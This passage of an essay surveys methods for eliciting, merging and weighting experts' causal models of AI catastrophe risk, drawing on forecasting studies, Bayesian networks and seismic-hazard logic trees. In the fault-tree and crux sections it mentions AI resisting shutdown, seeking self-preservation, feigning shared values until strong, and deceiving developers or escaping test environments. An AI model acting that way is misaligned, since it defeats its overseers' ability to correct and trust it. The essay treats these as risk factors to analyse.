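Causal claims and forecasts make up two-thirds of the roots, far more than their share of what people said. In one pair, the AI scientist Yann LeCun argues that the risks are manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can control a superintelligence forever. The models found three roots. The first is a forecast about whether AI will become powerful gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is a causal question about whether good AI systems can counter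 rogue ones. The third is a factual question about whether the history of countermeasures to new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

The distinction between causal disagreements and forecasts doesn't match the one between structural and parametric disagreements. If LeCun counts on good AI systems to stop rogue ones and Yampolskiy's model has no such defence, they disagree about structure. If both include the defence but one thinks it works 90% of the time and the other 5%, their disagreement is parametric, though it is still about a causal claim. So the 40.1% can't be taken as the share of disagreement that is structural.

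The method probably also misses many disagreements about numbers. It counts two premises as conflicting only if they are incompatible, and the models had instructions to ignore pairs of claims that merely say something is possible. If one guest says AI could kill everyone and another says it could turn out fine, their claims don't count as conflicting, even if the first guest puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 60% and the second puts it at 1%.

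Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains of reasoning without reservation, but they worked from summaries written by the language models and did not check how disagreements were sorted into types. The 9,182 pairs come from only 193 conclusions, each used many times. Koçak and colleagues account for this reuse in their margins of error and still find that causal disagreements are more common than the share of causal premises would predict. They acknowledge that people's stated reasons may differ from their private ones, and guests on a technology podcast may not argue the way other experts do.

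Koçak and colleagues say that the adversarial collaboration also traced the dispute to causal models and forecasts, with little moral conflict. That leaves out much of what Rosenberg and colleagues emphasised, namely disagreement about what counts as good evidence. None of the five types of premise covers this kind of disagreement. In some cases that didn't fit, Koçak and colleagues classified disputes about whether evidence or methods justify a belief under values, and they suggest that such disputes may deserve their own category.

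### Tools, agents and unfamiliar ideas

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed with nine statements. He describes two worldviews. In the first, AI is a controllable tool, future systems will have no goals of their own, people can always switch them off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

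Someone who holds the tool view might well reject an event like "the system seeks power", so the disagreement between these worldviews seems structural. But the evidence that experts form two distinct groups is weak. Field found that their answers were correlated, but they would also be correlated if experts were spread evenly along a single scale from relaxed to worried. Broad statements can also hide disagreement. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% also agreed that such risks are generally overstated.

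Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Only 21% of the experts knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and those less familiar with it were more likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety. Safety researchers, fewer than a tenth of the sample, were both familiar with the ideas and unusually worried, so they may account for much of the correlation.

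Field also gave each expert one of four short readings, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and found no clear difference in how their opinions changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration read the arguments for concern and discussed them for a median of 80 hours, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points. Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain some experts' doubts, but it doesn't explain those of these skeptics. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, so his percentages may not represent AI experts in general.

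### The same conclusion for different reasons

A study that compares only totals will miss disagreements between people who, like Ana and Ben, reach the same total for different reasons. For example, two reviewers might both accept an AI company's claim that its current model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, one mainly because the model's abilities are limited and the other mainly because of its training and safeguards.

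The reasons behind a risk estimate matter because they affect how it changes with new information. Suppose two reviewers both put the risk at 1%. The first thinks there is a 2% chance that the model is capable of causing a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that it would cause one if it were. The second puts these chances at 50% and 2%. If the next model is certainly capable, the first reviewer's estimate rises to 50% and the second's to 2%. Unlike Ana and Ben, these reviewers share a structure and disagree only about its parameters.

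### What these studies cannot separate

Distrust and structural disagreement can produce the same forecasts. One question in the adversarial collaboration was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. A yes would lower the median concerned participant's estimate to 6% but wouldn't change the median skeptic's. For the median pair on this question, learning the answer should widen the gap between their estimates by about 10%. A skeptic might ignore the researchers because she thinks alignment has little effect on whether humanity survives, which would be a structural disagreement, or because she accepts that alignment matters but distrusts their judgement. She gives the same conditional probability in either case. Each camp's most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people it already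 trusted would change their minds.

The choice of reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster treats as similar, is just as hard to isolate. Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would soon be gone, while the concerned participants thought it was that the species would survive alongside something smarter. A forecaster who starts from a reference class may have no causal model in mind, so she may simply choose conditional probabilities that fit the total she started with.

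Even a detailed definition can make people with similar views appear to disagree. One reader commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the collaboration that extinction seemed perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome of some kind, which made the focus on extinction confusing. The reader's probabilities were otherwise similar to the concerned group's, but the reader could look much more skeptical on a question about extinction alone.

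Small changes in a question's wording can also change the answers people give. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and three other sides that might have one. Someone could reasonably answer 1/6 when asked how confident to be that a star will come up, but might answer 4/6 when asked whether a star could come up. Two experts with the same knowledge could give these two answers because they understood the question differently.

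A similar problem affects the cruxes. Suppose a question asks whether an AI system will have resisted being shut down by 2030. A skeptic may imagine a laboratory test that only technically meets the wording, while a concerned participant imagines a system holding out against a government. Their conditional probabilities will be far apart, even though they might react the same way to the same event.

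## How to collect causal structures from experts

Experts can read the same question differently, so the least restrictive way to collect causal structures starts with the meaning of the terms.

### Card sorting

In 2021 the MTAIR team proposed a version of pile sorting, a method from sociology and anthropology. An interviewer gives the expert cards with terms related to AI safety and asks her to group them in whatever way helps her make sense of them. She can copy a card that belongs in two groups and add cards for anything missing. As she sorts, the interviewer asks why she put certain cards together, how they are related, and whether others would agree.

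Each session produces a final arrangement and a set of notes, which the team planned to compare across experts. An expert who thinks the term "high-level machine intelligence" doesn't refer to anything definite can say so before anyone asks her to estimate when it will arrive.

The team admitted it had not worked out how to summarise the results, except through long written discussion. An analyst could count how often experts group each pair of cards together, but forty cards make 780 pairs, and the counts would leave out the experts' reasons. The groups also don't show how an expert thinks the cards are causally related. Two experts might both put "race between developers" with "careless deployment", one because she thinks the first causes the second, and the other because he blames both on weak regulation.

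### Drawing a graph

An expert starts with a blank page or a draft diagram, adds or deletes events, and draws an arrow from each cause to its effect. If she also gives the probability of each event for every combination of its direct causes, the result is a Bayesian network.

Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi (BARD) is one established protocol for collecting a causal structure from a group. Members choose the variables, then draw the arrows, then estimate the probabilities. At each stage they work alone before seeing and discussing one another's work, and a facilitator helps them combine it into one graph. A combined graph suits a group that needs a single answer, but a researcher studying disagreement should also keep the individual graphs, because the combined one may leave out a minority's objection.

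Everyone also has to mean the same thing by an arrow. In the MTAIR team's model, an arrow means that knowing about one variable helps to estimate another, whether or not the first causes the second. Under that rule, two experts can draw the arrow between two variables in opposite directions without disagreeing. If arrows stand for causes, the same two graphs imply conflicting predictions about a policy's effects.

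People can also draw a graph that doesn't match their own beliefs. *It's dangerous to calculate p(doom) alone, take this* gives the example of breaking down the claim that AI scaling will continue. The person drawing the graph would probably forget some requirements, which would make the probability too high, and some alternative paths, which would make it too low. The graph could then produce a total that this person rejects.

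### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the adversarial collaboration, has also used conditional trees. An interviewer names an outcome, such as extinction from AI by 2100, and the expert proposes earlier events that would change her forecast a lot. Each event becomes a branching point. For example, an expert who puts the risk at 10% might ask whether governments will ban the training of larger models by 2030. She might give a ban a 20% chance and put the risk at 2% with a ban and 12% without one.

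Researchers can compare the questions by having other forecasters answer them and calculating how much each answer should change their estimates. In the institute's own test, questions from these interviews were much more informative about extinction risk than popular AI questions on forecasting sites, judging by superforecasters' answers. The comparison measures how much forecasters expect to change their minds and doesn't test their accuracy.

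A branch can be good evidence about the risk while having little causal effect on it. For example, an expert might choose a question about whether researchers she trusts will become less worried. Trees from different experts may also have no questions in common. If ten experts propose three questions each, every expert has to give a probability for each event and the risk if it happens, about sixty numbers in all, before all the answers can be compared.

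### Extracting graphs from written arguments

Many experts have already published their reasoning, so an analyst can try to extract a graph from it without taking up their time. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) describes AMTAIR, a system that uses large language models to do this. It first extracts the claims and the arrows between them. It then lists every probability the graph needs (more than a hundred for Carlsmith's argument), takes numbers from the text where the author gives them, and infers the rest.

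AMTAIR processed a paper on near-term AI and existential risk in under two minutes, while two people each spent four to six hours extracting a graph from it by hand. According to an appendix to the thesis, the two people's graphs overlapped by about 85% on the main causal links. Their probabilities differed more, with a correlation of about 0.6 and gaps of up to 30 percentage points. Both were reading the same paper, so this doesn't show that experts with different views of AI would draw similar graphs.

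There is little evidence that AMTAIR is accurate. The appendix reports some accuracy scores, but the thesis's chapter on the system leaves full validation to future work and describes what testing "would likely reveal". The chapter also prints part of the system's graph of Carlsmith's argument, and the graph contains a serious error. It gives a 20.8% chance that humanity loses power, with a 95% chance of catastrophe if that happens and none otherwise. This implies a total risk of about 20%, but the graph gives 5%. Carlsmith's first three answers multiply to exactly 20.8%, so the system seems to have skipped his fourth and fifth.

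Language models may also get the arrows wrong. In *Unterstützung des Modellierungsprozesses von Bayes'schen Netzwerken durch Large Language Models*, a student thesis, models judged whether one event makes another more likely, less likely or neither. They were right at most 78% of the time, and their assessments of their own answers did not help identify the correct ones.

Some passages also have more than one reasonable graph. Meyer's appendix gives two for a short passage about AI systems that seek resources and try to preserve themselves. One is a chain from advanced AI to unaligned goals to catastrophe. The other has separate arrows to catastrophe from resource-seeking, self-preservation and a failure of alignment. Only the second graph lets a reader change the probability that alignment fails without also changing the probability that AI seeks resources. Another appendix raises the question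 of whether AI that helps a regime monitor its citizens causes a stable repressive regime or is part of what defines one. The original author could answer such questions, so it makes sense to send her the graph for correction.

### The map of the doom debate

A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tried to build one structure that everybody could accept. In 2026 Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, presented an online tree in which users set their own probabilities. Its basic rule is

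P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not A) × P(E | not A)

where E is the danger, such as an existential catastrophe within 30 years, and A means that AI makes the danger more likely. The tree then divides A according to whether most of the danger comes from one AI system or several. If it comes from one, the next questions are whether that system has an internal model of the catastrophe and whether it expects to cause one.

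According to a follow-up post, the branches at each level can't overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 100%. Every future therefore belongs somewhere on the tree, which avoids a fault of both stage models and survival-condition models. Answering 50% throughout, as the reset button does, gives a 50% probability of catastrophe, compared with 1.6% for six stages and 98.4% for six survival conditions. Building the tree also led the team to take more seriously the possibility that a powerful, otherwise aligned system could cause a catastrophe by mistake.

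The user guide describes no way to add or remove a branch, so users can't add a distinction that they need. They can ignore one that they find useless by setting a branch's probability to zero or overriding everything below a chosen point. They can also change the danger and the time frame.

This limitation came up quickly in the comments. Two readers thought the question about an internal model was irrelevant. One wanted questions about the speed of AI progress, whether current alignment techniques will keep working, and how governments will respond. The other cared most about the difficulty of alignment and the chance of a strong treaty banning dangerous development. A reply conceded that parts of a shared structure will be meaningless to some people and essential to others.

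Suppose two users both put the risk at 5% with a treaty and 50% without one. The first gives a treaty an 80% chance and the second gives it 20%, so their total risk estimates are 14% and 41%. The map's crux-finding tool replaces one user's answer with the other's at each point and shows how far the total moves. But the map has no question about a treaty, so the tool would show several smaller disagreements on other branches, even though the chance of a treaty explains the whole gap.

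Users can also compare their views with preset views for prominent figures, but Herrington and colleagues warn that AI generated these presets from public statements and that those people have not endorsed them.

Even the team's members did not all want the same structure. One of them explains in *are we locked into p(doom)* that an earlier shared tree had about a dozen points on what AI can do and only two on the world around it. The author thought the world mattered more, and built a separate tool with the formula

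P(doom) = P(M) × P(C) × P(lock-in)

Here M means dangerous conditions in the world can change, C means AI can change them, and lock-in means they get worse faster than people can correct them. The author believes AI already does harm of this kind, for example through recommendation algorithms. If so, the probabilities of M and C are presumably close to 100%, and the overall probability depends almost entirely on whether people can correct the damage fast enough. The published map has no separate question about that.

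### Why a vote on the arrows can fail

An obvious way to combine several experts' graphs is to keep every arrow that most of the experts accept. Suppose three experts consider how distrust between governments, secrecy about AI research, and racing to build AI affect one another.

| Expert | Causal chain |
|---|---|
| First | Distrust → secrecy → racing |
| Second | Secrecy → racing → distrust |
| Third | Racing → distrust → secrecy |

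Two of the three experts accept the arrow from distrust to secrecy, two accept the one from secrecy to racing, and two accept the one from racing to distrust. The majority's graph is therefore a loop, although no expert drew one. The usual way of calculating probabilities doesn't work on a loop, because each event depends on another that has to come first.

Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, give an example of the same kind about crop yields, famine and political conflict. They prove that with three or more variables, no method of combining graphs can meet all of these conditions:

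- It works for any set of loop-free graphs.
- It always produces a loop-free graph.
- It decides on each arrow using only the experts' opinions of that arrow, and doesn't favour including or excluding it.
- It doesn't simply copy one expert's graph every time.

An analyst has to give up at least one condition. One option is to require a larger majority. With m variables, a loop is impossible if every arrow needs the support of more than (m − 1)/m of the experts. A loop would have at most m arrows, and fewer than 1/m of the experts would reject each one, so at least one expert would have to accept them all. That is impossible because every expert's own graph is free of loops.

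This threshold is very demanding. With six variables and twelve experts, an arrow would need eleven votes, so the combined graph may have hardly any arrows even when the experts largely agree. For example, they might all believe that racing raises the risk of catastrophe but disagree about whether it does so by reducing testing, weakening security or increasing secrecy. No single arrow would have much support, so the combined graph would not show that racing raises the risk.

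Another option is to vote on the arrows one at a time and reject any that would complete a loop. In the example, whichever arrow comes last is rejected, so the person who sets the order decides the result. An analyst could instead choose the loop-free graph that differs least in total from the experts' graphs, but here the three experts' own graphs tie.

The most useful way to avoid loops in models of AI risk is probably to date the events, though this makes the graph larger. Bradley and colleagues show that loops can't arise if the experts agree on the order of events and accept only arrows from earlier events to later ones. For example, distrust in 2027 could increase secrecy in 2028, which could increase racing in 2029 and distrust again in 2030. The three experts may then find that they were describing the same feedback from different starting points.

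Averaging the experts' probabilities without using their graphs causes a different problem, because the average can link events that every expert considers unrelated. Suppose two experts agree that two events are unrelated, but one gives each event a 90% chance and the other gives each a 10% chance. As in the earlier example of a shared cause, their average chance of both events is 41%, whereas two unrelated events at 50% each would have a 25% chance of both happening. Bradley and colleagues would settle the graph first and then combine only the probabilities it needs.

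### Merging the parts that agree

Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, merge models only if they are compatible. Each model needs arrows between variables and an equation for how each variable depends on its causes. Roughly, two models are compatible if, for every variable they share, one model has at least as much detail about its causes and is otherwise consistent with the other. The merged model uses the more detailed equation for each shared variable. Alrajeh et al. prove that the merged model has no loops and preserves the conclusions of both original models.

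For example, one expert thinks that poor crop yields and political conflict both cause famine directly, and another agrees but adds that corruption causes political conflict. Their models can be compatible, because the second only adds detail. A third expert thinks that political conflict causes famine only by reducing crop yields. That contradicts the first expert's direct arrow from conflict to famine, and adding detail won't fix it. Ana and Ben disagree similarly. She thinks powerful AI can cause a catastrophe only by seeking power, while he thinks people might also hand over control to it.

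An analyst may be able to merge parts of models even when the whole models are incompatible. Alrajeh and colleagues discuss two accounts of how prisoners become radicalised, one based on a prison in Pennsylvania and the other on prisons in Texas. Both include order in the prison as a factor, but one attributes it to corruption, lax management and prisoners' freedom to move around, and the other to overcrowding pressures and deprivation, among other causes. The analyst can separate this part and merge others, such as the part about prisoners' contact with radical communities.

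The two accounts of order may not conflict, since each expert could have focused on different causes. Friedenberg and Halpern (2020) extend the approach to such cases in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*. This extension could matter for AI, where a specialist in training methods and a specialist in regulation might list different causes of careless deployment without rejecting each other's.

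Alrajeh and colleagues assume that experts who use the same variable mean the same thing by it. In AI risk they often don't. For example, they disagree about what "alignment" and "planning" mean. Two graphs might merge without any formal conflict and produce a model that neither expert would recognise. Experts therefore need to agree on definitions before an analyst compares their arrows. Where real conflicts remain, the analyst has to keep several models and decide how much weight to give each.

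### The cost in time, and whether it improves forecasts

Letting experts choose the structure can take far more of their time than giving them a questionnaire. Carlsmith's six premises need six probabilities, because his model covers only the case in which every premise is true. A Bayesian network in which each of six yes-or-no events depends on all the earlier ones needs 63 probabilities. Leaving out arrows reduces the number, but experts have to agree on which ones to leave out.

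The blogger Scott Alexander objects to detailed argument maps because even a simple claim, such as that lockdowns hurt the economy, leads to many further questions about size, alternatives and values. In *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, Joyce replies that the map should include all those questions because the debate does. That supports making a large map as a record of the debate, but it is a poor reason to ask every expert for a probability at every point on it. It would take less of experts' time to have them correct a draft graph, then give numbers only where the answer could noticeably change the total.

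It seems that no one has directly tested whether experts forecast better with structures they chose themselves. When the MTAIR team described card sorting, it had tried the method only internally. Early experiments with BARD measured how well people solved preset reasoning problems. A proper test could randomly assign forecasters to use either a fixed set of steps or their own graphs on questions that will have answers within a year or two, then compare their accuracy.

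Forecasters who start with a blank page might well do worse, because they may neglect causes that aren't in front of them, as the mechanics did when judging why a car wouldn't start. A sensible compromise is to have each expert draw a graph alone, then show her the events that other experts included and let her revise her graph.

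## How to weight rival models

Some experts will still hold contradictory models after they have agreed on definitions and merged the compatible parts of their graphs. An analyst who needs a single figure can then build a larger model that includes both sides of the dispute, or keep the models separate and average their results.

### Putting both views into one model

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) represents both sides of a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in one fault tree. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a superintelligent AI was likely to have goals people wouldn't want, and might hide them until it could take over. Goertzel disagreed with several of the book's main arguments.

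In the fault tree, a catastrophe requires six conditions: a self-improving AI system is possible, someone creates one, attempts to contain it fail, people fail to give it safe goals, it fails to give itself safe goals, and no other agent deters it. Baum and colleagues set the probabilities of three of these conditions to 100% for simplicity, because the dispute concerned only the other three.

| Event | Bostrom's view | Goertzel's view | Probability if Bostrom is right | Probability if Goertzel is right | Weight on Bostrom |
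|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | A weak system may pretend to share human values until it is strong | It will give itself away before it learns to deceive people | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| People fail to give it safe goals | Human values are very hard to instil | They are harder to learn than most things, but not extraordinarily hard | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| It fails to give itself safe goals | It will protect whatever goals it has | Superintelligent minds may converge on similar values | 95% | 50% | 90% |

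Neither man supplied these probabilities. Baum and colleagues estimated what each man's arguments implied, and chose the weights according to how convincing they found the arguments. For each event, they averaged the two probabilities:

P(event) = W_B × P_B + W_G × P_G

where W_B and W_G are the weights on Bostrom and Goertzel, which add up to 100%. The results are 51%, 55% and 90.5%, which multiply to about 25%. Bostrom's figures alone give 51%, Goertzel's alone give 10%, and equal weights give 26%.

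The dispute about how AI systems behave has become a dispute about the probabilities of three events, so an analyst can check which part of it matters most. Bostrom's figures give a total of 51%. Replacing only his figure for containment with Goertzel's lowers the total to 43%. Replacing only the figure for the goals a system gives itself lowers it to 27%, and replacing only the figure for the goals people give the system lowers it to 23%.

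A simple average of the two men's totals is 31%, but averaging their estimates for each event separately, with equal weights, gives a total of 26%. The lower figure depends on the assumption that if Bostrom is right about one event, he is no more likely to be right about the others. If a single underlying view of AI explains his position on all three, 31% is the better average.

The fault tree also leaves out a route to catastrophe that Goertzel's own view allows. He accepts that superintelligent minds might converge on values abhorrent to people, so a system that started with safe goals could drift away from them. But the tree produces a catastrophe only if people initially fail to give the system safe goals. On Goertzel's figures, they succeed 60% of the time. If a fifth of those systems later became dangerous, and containment failed half the time, his total would rise from 10% to 16%.

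Baum and colleagues warn that both men could be wrong, and that including other positions could move the total to almost anywhere between 0% and 100%. They also think 25% is probably too high, partly because a self-improving system might never be created. A larger model works best when both sides accept the events it includes and disagree about what makes them likely. This model still can't represent the view that an AI system's "goals" don't refer to anything definite.

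### Averaging the results of separate models

If the models stay separate, the usual way to combine them is a weighted average. Write C for the catastrophe, M₁ to Mₙ for the models and w₁ to wₙ for their weights, which add up to 100%. Then

P(C) = w₁ × P(C | M₁) + … + wₙ × P(C | Mₙ)

Suppose a stage model gives 5%, a survival-condition model gives 60% and an outside view gives 0.5%. These results are invented, but real estimates differ by at least as much. The table compares the weighted average with the geometric mean of odds, the rule used to get the 1.6% in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*.

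| Rule | Equal weights | A tenth of the total weight moves from the outside view to the survival-condition model | Equal weights, but the outside view gives 0.0005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 21.8% | 27.8% | 21.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.8% | 11.5% | 0.7% |

Even with the weights fixed, the choice of rule for combining models changes the total by a factor of three. Moving a tenth of the weight from a model that gives 0.5% to one that gives 60% raises the weighted average by about 6 percentage points.

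The weighted average is correct if exactly one of the models is right and each model's weight is the probability that it is the right one. Under equal weights, the survival-condition model contributes 20 of the 21.8 percentage points. A total below 5% requires giving that model less than a twelfth of the weight, however low the other models' results are.

The geometric mean of odds treats the results as several imperfect opinions about the same event, without requiring any model to be right. It averages them on a scale where going from 1% to 10% counts as much as going from 10% to 55%. That may suit forecasters who have all considered the same evidence. But it also gives a very low answer enormous influence, as the last column shows, and a single answer of zero makes the combined estimate zero.

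For rival causal models, the weighted average is easier to defend. If we don't know which of three structures is right, a one-third chance that the risk is 60% makes the overall risk at least 20%, however low the other models' results are. But this reasoning holds only if the weights are real probabilities, so they need a justification.

### Why past results can't supply the weights

Bayesian model averaging sets the weights by how well each model has predicted what has happened so far. If D is the evidence, then

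new weight of Mᵢ = wᵢ × P(D | Mᵢ) ÷ [w₁ × P(D | M₁) + … + wₙ × P(D | Mₙ)]

Weather forecasters can use this rule because they soon find out whether it rained. Jackson and colleagues note that the rule has given forecasters well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the unweighted models did.

Updating the weights on outcomes would help very little with models of AI catastrophe. Suppose the three results above are risks spread evenly over the next 75 years, and the models start with equal weights. After ten years without a catastrophe, the weight on the survival-condition model would fall only from 33% to 31%. If a catastrophe did happen, there might be nobody left to change the weights. Jackson and colleagues describe the same difficulty for AI risk models in general, noting that waiting for the outcomes that could validate them would defeat their purpose.

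The rule also assumes that one of the listed models is true. If none is, more data will usually shift weight towards the model that fits the data best, even if that model predicts the catastrophe poorly.

An analyst could instead score the models on smaller events, such as how often AI systems deceive their developers or break out of test environments. But a model could predict these events accurately and still be wrong about whether they lead to a catastrophe.

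### How earthquake experts choose weights

Earthquake engineers have a similar problem, because properly testing a hazard model would take thousands of years of data and historical records often cover only a few centuries. Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023), in *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*, review how engineers estimate the chance that shaking at a given place will exceed a given strength.

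The standard tool is a logic tree, which splits wherever experts disagree about a model or a number. One split might be over how often earthquakes of each size occur, and the next over how much the shaking weakens with distance. The weights at each split add up to 100%. If the experts give one model of earthquake frequency 60% and one model of shaking 70%, the path that uses both has a weight of 42%. Multiplying each path's result by its weight and adding the products gives the tree's average hazard, the same formula as for the three AI models.

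American guidelines from 1997 set out how experts should weight rival models. Some scientists propose models, a panel judges how credible the models are, and an integrator combines the panel's judgements. The experts only have to agree that the final weights represent the panel or the wider scientific community, even if they disagree about the models or the weights themselves. The integrator can count every expert equally or give less weight to one whose view is unusual.

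New Zealand's 2022 national hazard model shows why engineers rely on judgement even when they have plenty of data. Bradley, Bora and colleagues (2024), in *The Ground-Motion Characterization Model for the 2022 New Zealand National Seismic Hazard*, describe a database of 32,349 recordings from 5,067 earthquakes, but few were made within 50 kilometres of an earthquake above magnitude 6, where recordings matter most for the hazard. The team compared the candidate models with the data mainly to decide which to include, and used a structured expert elicitation to weight the nine it chose. AI researchers have even less relevant data, because they have many records of small failures but no record of a catastrophe.

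### Objections to the weights

The weighted average works as a probability only if the branches don't overlap and together cover every possibility. Bommer and Scherbaum, in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, question whether branches meet these requirements in practice. According to OpenQuake's *Logic-trees*, part of the manual for a program that calculates earthquake hazard, covering every possibility presumes knowledge that nobody can take for granted. Adding branches covers more possibilities but also makes it more likely that two branches are versions of the same model.

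Double counting could easily distort an average of AI risk models, since ten of the eleven that Bates found in 2022 were Carlsmith's model with new numbers. In the invented example, adding two more stage models that also give 5% would lower the equally weighted average from 21.8% to 15.1% without any new evidence about AI. An analyst can reduce the problem by dividing the weight first among families of models, then among the members of each family.

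The earthquake engineer Giuseppe Grandori and his colleagues objected that the results of several models are not a random sample. Someone chose which models to include, so both the average and the spread depend on that choice. Zanetti and colleagues quote this objection and add one about responsibility. There may be no expert on the panel who believes the combined model, and with so many people involved, it can be hard to say who is responsible for it. The 1997 guidelines make the integrator responsible. For an average of models of AI catastrophe, that would be the analyst who chose the models and set their weights.

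In *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, Musson (2012) defends treating model weights as probabilities. He argues that no model is true, and that a weight is the probability that a model is better than the others considered. Exactly one model must be the best, so the weights can properly add up to 100%.

This solves the problem with the weights but creates one for the average. Suppose the true risk from AI is 20%, and the models give 5%, 60% and 0.5%. The stage model's 5% is the closest, but it is only a quarter of the true risk. Even if we knew which model was best, its result might not be a good estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

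Engineers also disagree about what the average across rival models means. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, explain why with five biased coins, each with its own chance of landing heads, from 30% to 80%. If someone picks one of the five at random before every toss, 54% of the tosses will be heads in the long run. If she picks one coin and keeps tossing it, the long-run share of heads will match that coin's chance, which is not 54% for any of the five. Marzocchi et al. compare the choice between hazard models to the single unknown coin, and recommend reporting the full spread of results instead of treating the average as the true hazard.

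For a single toss, 54% is still the right probability to bet on. An AI catastrophe would also be a single event, so anyone who can't delay a decision should still use the average.

### Allowing for a mistaken argument

No list of models covers everything, and the reasoning behind any of them might be wrong. Ord and colleagues give a formula that allows for this. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". Then

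P(X) = P(A) × P(X | A) + P(not A) × P(X | not A)

A risk calculation gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe X if the argument A behind the calculation is sound. For example, a report might put the risk at one in a billion. If its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening when it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, almost all of it from the possible flaw.

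By one estimate, between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal's papers were examined as closely as those in the top journals. Flaws are probably at least that common, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

Allowing for even a small chance that Thorstad's reasoning is wrong greatly raises his estimate of one in five million. Suppose that chance is 1%, and the risk is 5% if he is wrong. The total risk is then 0.05%, which is 2,500 times his figure. To stay near one in five million, he would need extraordinary confidence in his argument, or would have to think the risk tiny even if the argument failed.

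Ord and colleagues expected the correction to matter mainly for very low and very high estimates, because a small chance of error barely changes a moderate one. But arguments about AI may have a large chance of error. If the argument for a 5% risk has a 30% chance of being unsound, the total risk could be 3.8% or 15.5%, depending on whether the risk is 1% or 40% when the argument is unsound. The correction also lowers high estimates. If the argument for a 98% risk has the same 30% chance of being unsound, and the risk is 10% when it is, the total is about 72%.

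Adding an entry for "something else" to model averaging makes the set of possibilities complete. The risk in that entry is hard to estimate because, by definition, nobody has a model of it. Dung rejected a catch-all survival story for the same reason.

A second argument can help if it rests on different assumptions. If two independent arguments each have a 30% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 9%. Two versions of Carlsmith's argument wouldn't lower the chance this much, because a flaw in the structure they share would undermine both.

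### Weighting a causal model against outside views

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns Carlsmith's argument into an interactive causal model and lets users weight it against outside views. The outside view has a fixed weight of 1, so entering 3 for the causal model makes it count three times as much. Users can also give some of Carlsmith's reviewers more weight than others.

The MTAIR team list five kinds of past case or prediction that might inform the outside view:

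- what happened to other animals when humans became more capable
- how reliable earlier arguments about existential risk have been
- whether this century is likely to be the most important in history
- how accurate futurists have been
- how accurate predictions about transformative technology have been

Users rate how strongly the outside-view considerations by themselves support a catastrophe, from 0 for no risk to 1 for certainty, rather than calculating a frequency from these cases. Suppose someone uses the reviewers' 9.15% for the causal model and 1% for the outside view. An ordinary weighted average is 7.1% if the causal model counts three times as much as the outside view, and 5.1% if they count equally. The PIBBSS fellows who discussed the model recommended equal weights, which would give the outside view more influence than it had by default.

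Some of the five considerations fit this arrangement badly. The displacement of other animals is an argument about how dangerous AI might be, but a poor record among futurists is mainly a reason to distrust the causal model. In the formula for mistaken arguments, that record lowers P(A) but provides no estimate of P(X | not A), the risk if the model is wrong. A user who dislikes futurism might lower both the weight on Carlsmith's model and her rating for the outside view, and so count the same doubt twice.

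The team wanted to treat conflicting causal models as competing experts, but the only detailed one they included is Carlsmith's. They suggest adding a model in which success requires technical alignment, good decisions about deployment, and coordination. Without it, users can't divide weight between a stage model like Carlsmith's and a survival-condition model, although the team say people should be uncertain about which is right. This weight could matter more than any other. If the stage model gives Carlsmith's 5% and the survival-condition model gives the 77.5% from Soares's illustration, moving a tenth of the weight changes the combined probability by about 7 points.

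The fellows thought Carlsmith's structure was biased towards optimism. They didn't think the answer was simply to replace it with one biased towards pessimism.

### When to leave the models separate

David Keith, who studied climate change, argued in *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?* (1996) that analysts sometimes shouldn't average experts who have different models, because the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that it is right. He suggested working through the policy question separately with each expert's judgements. If they all lead to the same policy, analysts don't need to combine them. If they don't, an average would hide from policymakers that the choice depends on which expert is right.

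A precaution might halve the risk from AI but do as much harm as 2 percentage points of risk. It would bring a net gain of 28 points if the risk is 60%, as in the pessimistic model, but a net loss of 1.75 points if the risk is 0.5%, as in the optimistic one. The precaution is worthwhile on average if the pessimistic model has more than about a 6% chance of being right, so people who weight the two models very differently could still agree on the policy.

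The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also leaned towards using several models, partly because different questions need different models. Deciding whether an AI system has crossed a danger threshold may require a cautious upper estimate of the risk, while choosing between safety measures requires an accurate account of how each measure works. Dung's upper and lower bounds would suit the threshold question better than an average would.

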